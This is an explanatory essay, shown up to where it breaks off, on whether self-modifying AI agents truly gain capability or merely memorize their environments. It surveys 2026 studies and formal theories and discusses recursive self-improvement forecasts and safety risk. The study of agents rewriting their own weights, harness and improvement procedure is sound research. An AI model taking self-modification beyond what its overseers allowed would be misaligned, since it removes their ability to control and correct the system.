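# When a self-modifying agent's improvement amounts to memorizing its environment

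## Self-modifying agents, successors and two kinds of gain

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that can change its own weights, memory or code, or the rules it uses to make such changes. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that sufficiently capable machines could design even more capable ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces the attempts since then, from 1980s programs that rewrote their own rules of thumb to today's agents, which run on language models and edit the software around them. When such an agent scores higher after a change, the score alone is not enough to tell whether it became more capable or stored solutions to the particular tasks used to test it.

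An agent observes, acts, observes the result, and repeats this loop until it reaches a goal or has to stop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses this definition in its survey of 1,250 papers. Under it, a language model counts as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and a memory, but not when it answers a single question. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and is scored in, including the tasks and the marking. It might be a code repository, a simulated kitchen or a set of exam questions. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, gives the score. The survey includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement, because a new version can only be better by some standard, and traces the typical failures of self-improving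 systems to their dependence on an evaluator.

Ren and colleagues describe the agent at step t as a pair, (θₜ, Σₜ). θ is the weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training, and Σ is the prompts, memory, tools and control code around them, which many researchers call the harness. A step of self-improvement uses material from the agent's own activity, such as its failures or the edits it proposes, to turn (θₜ, Σₜ) into a successor, (θₜ₊₁, Σₜ₊₁). Working notes that the agent discards at the end of a task belong to neither θ nor Σ, so an agent that has a good idea during a task and then forgets it has not produced a successor.

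A successor may be no better than the agent it replaces. *RSI-Env* (2026) is a test environment where an agent may retrain its model, modify its harness, or both. A controller checks that a proposed replacement loads and runs, but the instructions to the agent state that such checks "establish executability, not capability improvement".

### What an agent can change

Most systems change weights by further training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) ruled out training. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters its own weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session in which it could write new values directly. Much of the model's trouble with the problems came from getting stuck. On one problem, it repeated a single sentence 549 times, until it hit the length limit. The model could try an edit on practice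 problems and then submit or withdraw it, and in five of the first eight sessions it withdrew its edit. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems that no session had used.

Strictly speaking, memory is part of the harness, but an agent can fill its memory without changing any code. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) let a 9-billion-parameter model carry records of earlier attempts into later tasks while its weights stayed fixed. They used 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of file-system tools, a simulated laboratory and a database. With the best rule for choosing which records to keep, average success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%.

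*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that modifies the rest of the harness. One agent rewrites the code of a second agent, whose job is to improve other programs, and each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, including a new search method and ways of compressing the agent's growing notes. The underlying language models stayed the same, and every version had the same budget per task, so a higher grade could not come from a larger budget.

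Finally, the improver is the part that proposes and makes the modifications. In the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure decided what the agent should change next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes modifications into one program and lets the system edit all of it. The system's additions to its own improvement procedure included a persistent memory and a way to track performance across versions.

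The layer where a change sits does not reveal the kind of gain, because an agent can put either a list of answers or a better general method into its weights, a memory file or its code.

### A maze example

Suppose an agent has to solve 100 mazes. Each maze is a map of walls with a start and an exit, and the agent has ten seconds per maze to produce a route. It uses a planner, a program that tries corridors and backs out of dead ends until it finds the exit. The planner can solve any maze given enough time, but it solves only 70 of the 100 within ten seconds.

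Overnight, with no time limit, the agent lets the planner finish all 100 mazes. It then builds a successor with the same planner and a table that pairs each maze with its route. The successor checks the table first and calls the planner only when it finds no entry. The next morning it scores 100 out of 100 on the same mazes and answers almost at once. On 100 new mazes of the same sort it scores 70, as its predecessor would have, and the failed lookups make it very slightly slower.

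The improvement is legitimate, since the routes are correct, the agent worked them out itself, and anyone who expects to meet those 100 mazes again should prefer the successor. But it is a mistake to read the jump from 70 to 100 as a gain in skill at mazes.

Suppose the agent had instead spent the night improving its planner to block off dead ends before the search begins. This successor solves 90 of the old mazes in time and 90 of the new ones. But anyone choosing between the two successors by their scores on the old mazes would pick the one with the table.

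Something close to this happens in working systems. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, studied skills, which are written procedures, checklists or pieces of code that an agent loads before it starts a task. They compared six methods of producing skills on six benchmarks with the same model. Five of the methods keep rewriting a skill in response to practice. In one run, an early edit added general checks on the output, which raised the score on the training tasks by 2.5 points and the score on new tasks by 10. A later edit changed an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one into an instruction to always create one. That edit raised the training score by 5 points, twice as much as the earlier edit had, but lowered the score on new tasks by 5.

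### Capability gain and task fitting

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for self-improving agents, takes its definition of self-improvement from *The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan and colleagues, 2026). A gain counts as self-improvement "to the extent that it persists" on instances, difficulty levels and tasks that the agent never met while it was changing, and as task fitting to the extent that it is limited to the training instances. Because "self-improvement" also names the whole process, whether or not it goes well, "capability gain" is the clearer term for the part that persists.

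The words "to the extent that" matter, because most real gains are a mixture. An agent could improve its planner and store the routes as well:

| Version of the agent | Old mazes solved | New mazes solved | Gain on old mazes | Gain on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 70 | 70 | | |
| Original planner with route table | 100 | 70 | +30 | 0 |
| Better planner | 90 | 90 | +20 | +20 |
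| Better planner with route table | 100 | 90 | +30 | +20 |

For the agent in the last row, two thirds of the gain on the old mazes carries over to new ones. Piao and colleagues measure this with what they call retention, the gain on new tasks minus the gain on training tasks. Retention is −30 for the route table alone, 0 for the better planner alone and −10 for the two together.

The measure compares gains rather than raw scores, which can mislead. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, an agent with no skill scored 15 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks because the test tasks were harder. A 15-point drop from training to test on that benchmark is therefore not evidence of task fitting.

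Of the 36 skills that Piao and colleagues tested, 21 raised the score on the training tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on new tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. This grouping is approximate because each benchmark had only 17 to 40 test tasks, so a single task could move a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Still, the partial cases outnumber the other two groups combined, as one would expect if fitting to the training tasks and gains in capability usually occur together.

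The distinction is a matter of degree in a second sense, because some gains transfer further than others. A better planner might help with new mazes of the same size but fail on larger ones. Xu and colleagues grade transfer on a scale from repeats of the same task to tasks that require a different ability. The evidence for the four systems above covers different degrees of transfer. Fan and colleagues tested their model on new problems from the same pool as the practice problems. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents faced new tasks in a familiar environment. AIDE² outperformed its starting version on four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, including one in weather forecasting, a field absent from the selection tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that improvers developed on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots still produced better agents for grading olympiad mathematics.

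*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a case closer to the literal mazes, in which an agent moves through rooms and carries out tasks. The agent used practice tasks to find and check an edit to itself, and its success rate on unseen tasks then rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. About half of the unseen tasks took place in rooms where it had never practised, and its success rate on these rose from 37.8% to 42.2%. A stored floor plan cannot explain the modest gain in those rooms.

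### Three meanings of "memorizing the environment"

An agent can store answers to particular instances, as the route table does. It can also store facts that hold throughout an environment. If a maker always puts the exit in the east wall, a successor that tries eastward corridors first will be faster on new mazes from that maker and slower on mazes with exits in the west wall. Or the agent can learn how the environment works. Suppose the floors are icy, so that anyone who starts moving slides until they hit a wall. An agent that has learned this rule can plan a route through any icy maze, wherever the exit is. Few people would call that memorization, but the rule, like the routes, is information about the environment that the successor has and its predecessor lacked.

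Stored answers are the clearest form of task fitting. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) contrasts them with a more useful kind of memory, in which an agent identifies recurring subproblems and recombines what it learned from them. The overfitted skills in the study by Piao and colleagues fall in between. They contained column names and an output file from particular training tasks, which the agent treated as features of every task in the environment.

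Facts about an environment are harder to classify, as the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows. Tasks in one repository or database share code idioms, table conventions and interface behaviour. The researchers included each task once in the scored sequence and scored it before the agent could learn from it, so the agent could not simply repeat a stored answer. With access to its earlier attempts, the agent also made fewer lookups, which is consistent with reusing knowledge of the environment. Whether this is a capability gain depends on which tasks are used to test it. Knowing how one database names its columns helps with the next question about that database but not with questions about a different one, where a good routine for finding out such things would still help.

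Relying on stored facts also had a drawback for these agents, which often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. A stored fact saves effort only while it remains true, and an agent that skips these steps will not notice when the fact is out of date.

### Why the difference matters for forecasts and safety

Recursive self-improvement is the prospect that each round of improvement makes the next one easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as the defining feature and notes that a change to one component need not add to the capacity for further improvement. The maze agent's table adds nothing to that capacity, because the agent still needs a whole night for each new set of 100 mazes. A better planner would shorten the time needed for every later set. A forecaster who sees only the scores on the practised mazes sees steady progress in both cases.

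A real gain in capability may not make an agent better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry, which would not necessarily help it modify its own code. Srikanth and colleagues put one of their improved agents in charge of the rewriting, and it kept producing rewrites that the system accepted. But the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to show whether it did the job better than the human-designed agent it replaced. A forecast of accelerating progress therefore needs evidence that gains persist on new tasks, and separate evidence that they help with the next modification. Zhang and colleagues' improver did carry over to a new field, but they state that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

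Mistakes in either direction are a safety problem. People who mistake task fitting for capability will trust a successor with work it cannot do. In 10 of the 36 cases that Piao and colleagues examined, the agent did worse on new tasks with its skill than without any skill. If people instead dismiss a real capability gain as memorization, they will put too few safeguards around a more powerful system. Few measurements are good enough to settle such cases. After sorting 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues concluded that measuring self-improvement well enough for governance had the fewest papers of any niche in the field.

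## Improvement is defined relative to a set of environments

A capability gain carries over to tasks that the agent never encountered while it was changing. There are infinitely many such tasks, and no agent does well on all of them, so calling a successor better requires deciding which environments count and how much. The main theories of self-improvement and of machine intelligence differ on this, and therefore also on memorization.

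### The Gödel machine

The strictest test for a self-modification is mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Nobody has built a full version, and today's systems use statistical tests instead of proofs, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. But Ren and colleagues call the design the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement, so studying it can show what even a perfect test would fail to rule out.

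The machine starts with some ordinary, perhaps poor, software for acting in its environment, together with a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software (the searcher included), the rewards and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also state the goal as a utility function. In Schmidhuber's main example this is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

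u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, including its program, Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step and T is the last step. μ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The machine may not know μ, but the axioms restrict μ to a set M of possible distributions. M can include all computable distributions or only one, for a single, fully predictable environment.

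The searcher runs small programs that write proofs. In round i it takes every program whose prior probability is at least 2^(−i) and runs it for 2^i times that probability, counted in steps, so likelier programs get more time and all of them get more in each round. A program can extend a proof only in valid ways, for instance by citing an axiom or applying a rule of inference, which rules out false proofs as long as the axioms are sound. It also writes a candidate rewrite. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a statement of this form:

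u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The machine then checks that t₁ has not passed and hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite all of the software, including the searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the value of not switching, already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, because the searcher carries on if the machine does not switch. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it now is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The guarantee is relative to the utility function and the axioms, and it holds only if the axioms are consistent. The machine also has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that such improvements can exist.

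### A provable improvement can be a memorized one

The inequality compares expected rewards under the axioms and does not refer to new tasks. If the axioms describe one environment, the best rewrite may just be the solution to that environment.

Schmidhuber gives an example of this, although he uses it to show that proofs can be easy. The initial software is AIXI(t,l), a very general method by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that needs an enormous set-up phase before its first action. The environment gives the highest reward to an agent that presses a lever over and over, and the axioms are strong enough to show this. There is then a short proof that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. A successor that does nothing else just repeats one stored action. Elsewhere in the paper, Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb", and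 that the machine may then delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

Schmidhuber even treats unneeded generality as a defect. Hutter's HSEARCH looks for programs that provably solve every instance of a problem, including when the user wants the answer to just one. Schmidhuber calls this a waste of time, because a Gödel machine has to prove only what matters for its own goal.

The result changes if M also contains environments where the lever does nothing and the machine cannot yet tell which kind it is in. A rewrite that only presses the lever must then raise reward on average across all the environments in M. So a proof can exclude memorization, but only if the designer has put enough variety into the axioms. The proof shows that reward will rise under those axioms, but not that they cover the environments people care about.

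### Universal intelligence

The natural next step is to make the set of environments as wide as possible. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version scores a policy π like this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the environment's description length, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor. An agent has to bet on some explanation of what it has seen, and they want the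 measure to favour agents that bet on simple explanations.

Under these weights, a cached solution to one environment is worth almost nothing. Suppose an agent scores 0 in an environment whose shortest description has 200 bits, and its successor stores the perfect solution but is otherwise unchanged. V rises from 0 to 1, the largest rise possible, but Υ rises by only 2^(−200), or about 6 × 10^(−61). A successor that gains 0.01 in a single 20-bit environment adds about 10^(−8) to Υ. Matching that would take about 10^52 cached solutions to 200-bit environments. If a cached solution also works in other environments, it raises their terms in the sum too, but that part of the gain is not confined to one environment.

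Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. It scores very low because chess takes many bits to describe and the machine can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. That learner also relies on storage, but it fills its table with data from wherever it is placed, so it gains a little in almost every environment.

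Υ therefore penalizes an agent for being narrow, but not for relying on stored answers. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, when future rewards are discounted, an agent can get arbitrarily close to that score "simply by memorizing what AIXI would do for the first k steps". If the environment can send just four different signals, a table of those actions for 100 steps needs more than 10^59 entries, and there is no general procedure for filling them in because AIXI is incomputable. Still, an agent with this table would do well on tasks it had never met, so its gain would count as capability even though every action came from memory.

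Υ is incomputable because K is. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating Υ by generating environments from random programs and testing the agent in each. They also consider using the programs in order of length, shortest first, but note that the tester would then have to reset the agent between environments to stop it from learning the order. An agent that keeps its memory between environments could fit itself even to a test drawn from all computable environments.

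### The choice of reference machine

A universal computer can simulate any other if it first loads a translation program, so switching reference machines changes every description length by at most the length of that program. In sequence prediction, the switch therefore adds at most a constant number of errors.

Leike and Hutter show that agents which act have no such protection. They construct a reference machine that makes AIXI assign high prior weight to an environment that gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from some policy π. While the agent follows π, this environment looks like any other, so no observation counts as evidence against it, and the expected loss of reward keeps the agent from departing from π to test it. AIXI therefore follows π, however bad π is, unless π's expected future reward is already close to zero.

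The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores very close to the maximum. On another machine, AIXI scores close to 0 while the maximum is close to 1. On a machine with the 200-bit environment built in, describing that environment might take one bit, and caching its solution would then add as much as one half to the score instead of 2^(−200). Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

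Legg and Hutter anticipated part of this in 2007. They proposed allowing only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tested the idea in practice. The results were sensible with one simple, natural machine and stable under minor changes to it. This evidence covers only a few machines and a few algorithms, so it does not refute a theorem about all machines, but it suggests that the bad cases have to be built on purpose.

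Other replies look for a principle for choosing the right machine. One could require that an ordinary machine be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, but Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the ordinary machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry, which means roughly that an environment and its copy with the rewards reversed should count equally. An agent that replays stored actions without regard to reward would then lose in the copy whatever it gained in the original. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the physical universe as the reference machine, and measures a message by the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. It also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who founded this branch of theory, found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information,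 and that he considered the subjectivity a necessary feature.

Requiring a simple reference machine helps more with the narrower task of telling a stored solution from a general one than Leike and Hutter's results might suggest. A machine that describes a 200-bit environment in one bit must itself take roughly 200 bits to describe on an ordinary machine, because its own description has to contain the missing information. A tester who fixes a short reference machine in advance can therefore be sure that it hides no long solution, though it could still contain a short dogma such as "do nothing".

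Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, grant in *From AGI to ASI* that the choice may matter in practice. They also raise a separate criticism, that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in ours. Narrowing the set of worlds would address this criticism but would require further strong assumptions.

### No free lunch

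*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The obvious neutral alternative, giving every possible environment the same weight, is impossible for an infinite set, as Legg and Hutter note. For finite sets, it leads to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s.

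According to the theorem for search, any two methods that never try the same point twice perform identically on average across all functions from one finite set to another, with each function weighted equally. Wolpert proved a companion result that every learning method makes the same average number of errors on cases outside its training data, across all possible target functions.

For example, suppose an agent walks through three forks, and the right way at each is either left or right, which makes eight possible arrangements. The agent has learned the first two and must guess the third. Whatever the first two were, the third is left in one arrangement and right in another, so the agent is correct in four of the eight whether it continues the pattern, breaks it, or always goes left. On the first two forks, however, an agent that stored the answers is correct in all eight. If the world were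 like this, the only possible improvement would be task fitting, not capability gain.

This result comes from weighting all functions equally, which describes a world with almost no regularities. Fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 bits have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short programs. An equal average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, where there is nothing to learn. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley gave the exact condition for a tie. Search methods tie over a set of functions when shuffling the outputs of any function in the set always gives another function in the set, and otherwise they need not. Mazes, program code and weather lose their structure when shuffled this way, so the theorems allow a successor to be better than its predecessor across all of them.

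The no-free-lunch theorems do rule out improvement with no assumptions at all, and Leike and Hutter prove something similar without any averaging. They show that every policy has "buddy environments", which reward it and punish its rivals. Such an environment waits until two policies first act differently, then gives full reward forever after one policy's action and none after the other's. So no successor can do better in some computable environment without doing worse in another. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, this does not imply that gains and losses cancel out, but it does mean that "better in general" always depends on a judgement about which losses matter.

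### Efficiency in acquiring skill

All the measures so far score what an agent achieves. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected that achievement can be bought. With enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with a system that cannot do anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, over a stated scope of tasks. Leaving out some weights and averages, each task contributes

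generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

All three quantities are shares of a description length. Generalization difficulty is the part of the shortest solution to the test situations that is missing from the shortest solution to the training situations. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it gained during training. If the test repeats the training situations, generalization difficulty is zero, which makes the numerator zero, so even a perfect score receives no credit. Chollet also proposed limiting the scope to human abilities instead of averaging over all computable tasks.

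Chollet's definition, like Legg and Hutter's, is incomputable, so he built a benchmark inspired by it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require prior knowledge only of basic concepts such as objects, counting and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. For the second and third versions, the foundation that runs the series scores solvers on unpublished tasks.

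The best systems have now nearly solved these benchmarks. In the competition results of 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and the best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Commercial models have done better. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%.

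The harness had a large effect on these scores. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% at two thirds of the cost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model. The settings let the model keep what it had worked out about the game it was playing, without adding any solutions to the games. This is the kind of learning from little experience that Chollet's definition rewards.

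The scores are weaker evidence about prior knowledge, the other half of the denominator. The designers can limit how much prior knowledge a puzzle requires, but they cannot measure how much a system brings. A team that spends a year building a solver for grid puzzles, or a laboratory that trains a model on many similar games, adds prior knowledge that the scores don't account for. Hidden tasks rule out stored answers to those tasks, but they don't show how far the skill extends beyond the format. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field, makes this point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling the result impressive but saying that the key question is still how robust the ability is.

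### The successor with the route table

The maze agent could spend its night storing routes in a table, which gains 30 mazes if the old set comes back and none otherwise, or improving its planner, which gains 20 either way. A Gödel machine's choice depends on what its axioms imply about tomorrow's mazes. If the old mazes return with probability q, the table gains 30q mazes on average, so it is the better rewrite when q is above two thirds. The table is a provable improvement if q is 1, and the theory has no criterion that makes it inferior, but it fails the test if q is 0 because it gains nothing.

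The planner raises universal intelligence far more than the table does. Suppose that a program that generates random mazes takes 200 bits, and that specifying each particular maze takes another 50. An environment that keeps producing fresh mazes then takes about 200 bits to describe, while the environment with those 100 fixed mazes takes about 5,200. If V is the fraction of mazes solved, the table adds 0.3 × 2^(−5200) and the planner adds 0.2 × 2^(−200) from the fresh mazes alone. The general environment has more weight because it is simpler to describe. A reference machine with the 100 mazes built in would reverse the order, but describing that machine would take about 5,000 extra bits.

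The no-free-lunch theorems hardly apply to this case. The agent has the full map of every maze, so it can work out the route without guessing. It is limited by computing time, but the theorems count only the points that a method tries, not the computing between them.

Under Chollet's definition, the table counts for nothing, because the test repeats the situations from the night before. The better planner solves more new mazes, so it is a capability gain in the sense used so far. But the successor starts the day with the improved planning method built in, so the method counts as prior knowledge, and the credit for it goes to the agent that worked it out overnight. The successor is more intelligent in Chollet's sense only if it can now learn some further skill from less experience than its predecessor needed, and no number of solved mazes, old or new, would show that.

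## What an agent can gain from computation alone and what must come from its environment

The maze agent received nothing from outside while it worked overnight, turning the 100 maps it already had into a table of routes or a better planner. According to algorithmic information theory, an agent can gain very few bits of information through computation alone. But a successor with only a few more bits than its predecessor can be far more useful, so this limit does not rule out self-improvement in a closed system, although some writers have concluded that it does.

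### Mahoney's bound

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a formal definition of a self-improving program that Matt Mahoney drafted in 2008. In this definition, a goal is a function that scores every possible output. Program Q improves on program P if, roughly, Q has the better output after some number of steps and P never overtakes it. P₁ is self-improving if it outputs a program P₂ that improves on it, P₂ outputs a P₃ that improves on P₂, and so on without end. The programs receive no input except a fixed signal to produce the next version.

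Mahoney proved that the description length of these successors can hardly grow. To specify Pₙ, nobody has to write it out. It is enough to give P₁, the number n and a fixed instruction: run the program, run the program that comes out, and continue until you reach the n-th. If the instruction takes c bits, then

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + c

Writing the number of rounds of self-improvement, n, takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. Leaving aside the constant, the successor's description is only about 20 bits longer than the first program's after a million rounds, and about 30 bits longer after a billion. In a maze with four directions, a move takes 2 bits, so 20 bits can record ten moves of one route. Yampolskiy takes the result to imply "a very limited amount of knowledge gain" in practice.

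*A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), a mailing-list exchange, quotes Mahoney conceding that the definition does not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output would improve with more running time. He wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that use no outside information beyond what they start with, which would exclude machine learning, education and evolution.

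### When the agent receives data

Most agents in use do receive outside information. Let D be a complete record of everything that reached the agent while it was changing, including observations, scores, error messages and random numbers. Anyone with P₁, n and D could rerun the whole process and arrive at the same successor, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(D) + log₂ n + c

The successor can exceed the first program by at most the information it received, plus the same small allowance as before. This limit depends on K(D), not the size of the log, so a thousand copies of one error message add little more than a single copy.

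A verdict that only accepts or rejects a rewrite carries little information. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposed rewrites, and recording which seven takes at most about 34 bits. Scores, error messages and the random numbers used to choose a language model's words can carry far more.

For the maze agent, D is the set of maps. If the 100 mazes take about 5,200 bits to describe, the successor's description length can exceed its predecessor's by about that much. If each route has 40 moves at 2 bits each, the 100 routes take 8,000 bits to write out, but they add almost nothing to the description length because the planner can regenerate them from the maps.

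An agent can reach the upper bound without learning anything useful. For example, if it copies a file of random digits into its memory, its description length rises by the full length of the file.

### Running time

Description length does not account for how long a program takes to run. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible game is short, but no computer could finish calculating its first move. A successor that stored the results in a form it could use within seconds would play perfectly, and its description would be barely longer.

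*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, an online exchange, includes a blunt version of the argument against self-improvement. A machine can build only machines it could already simulate, so building them seems pointless. The reply is that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, imagines a program that breeds 10^44 artificial organisms in competition and prints out the winner. However capable the winner is, its description is no longer than the program's. This would limit self-improvement only if a more capable system needed a longer description. Yudkowsky rejects that assumption, since a few million random changes to the organisms would lengthen the description enormously without making them any more capable.

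In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that automata above a critical size could build others more complex than themselves. This need not contradict Mahoney's bound, because in the passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, von Neumann explains that by complexity he means "the potentiality to do things", which can grow while description length stays the same.

An agent cannot learn facts that could have been otherwise through computation alone. For example, it cannot work out the column names in an unfamiliar database by planning, or the location of the next exit if the maker chose it by tossing coins. Yudkowsky similarly argues that looking at the stars helps observers work out where they are in the universe, but teaches them little mathematics that they could not have worked out with their eyes closed. However, at least one general ability does require a long description.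 The *Contra Anton* exchange cites a proof that a predictor must be highly complex to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the computation an object embodies. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) defines the depth of a string x, at significance b, as the shortest running time of a program for x of length K(x) + b. The length is restricted because any string has a fast program that simply prints it. A random string is shallow because printing it is also the shortest way to produce it. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program produces it quickly. Given the maps and the planner, the route table is deep because a short program has to run the planner all night, and a fast program has to contain the routes,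 which makes it too long.

Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) describes a slow growth law, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In Bennett's example, a flask of sterile nutrient will not quickly produce bacteria by itself, but one bacterium from outside is enough to fill it, and the later copies add little depth. Similarly, an agent can download in a second a table that another agent spent a year computing, so the environment can supply the results of computation as well as facts. A sudden improvement with few new bits may mean that the agent found the results somewhere rather than computing them.

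Bennett also calls an object "ambitious" if it starts a computer on a long computation that eventually ends, whether or not anyone has carried it out. The original planner with its 100 maps is ambitious. An object is "wise" if it is deep and a large, interesting family of other deep objects is shallow relative to it. The route table is deep, but it makes little else easier to compute. A better planner comes closer to being wise, because it makes the routes of many unseen mazes easier to compute. Wisdom is the closest idea in this part of the theory to capability gain.

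### What an observer with limited time can learn

Depth measures time, while Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, fix the time and measure bits. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by the reasoning behind Mahoney's bound the trained network contains very little information. Yet its weights take up megabytes and encode openings, tactics and the relative value of pieces.

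To capture what such a system has gained, Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that run within a time limit T. For data X, they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to record the data once the program has made its predictions, so it is small when the predictions are good. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, short for "epistemic complexity": the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such an observer.

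One experiment tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly change colour according to their neighbours. Language models were trained to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models had little to learn and found the pattern almost at once. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the outcome looked like noise. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so computation by itself can produce something trivial, something that looks random, or structure worth learning.

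A further experiment with rule 54 compared two models. One predicted the final row directly and had to learn more and more about recurring patterns and their collisions. The other worked through the intermediate rows. It did worse with little computing, but above a certain budget it suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had found the simple rule itself. An agent that is short of time may thus need to store more than one that can work out the answer, and a large store does not by itself mean that the agent has memorized instances.

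### Closed training loops

Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that a model trained mainly on its own output will get worse. In Zenil's setup, a share α of each generation's training data comes from the world and the rest comes from the previous generation. Each successor learns to imitate the mixture.

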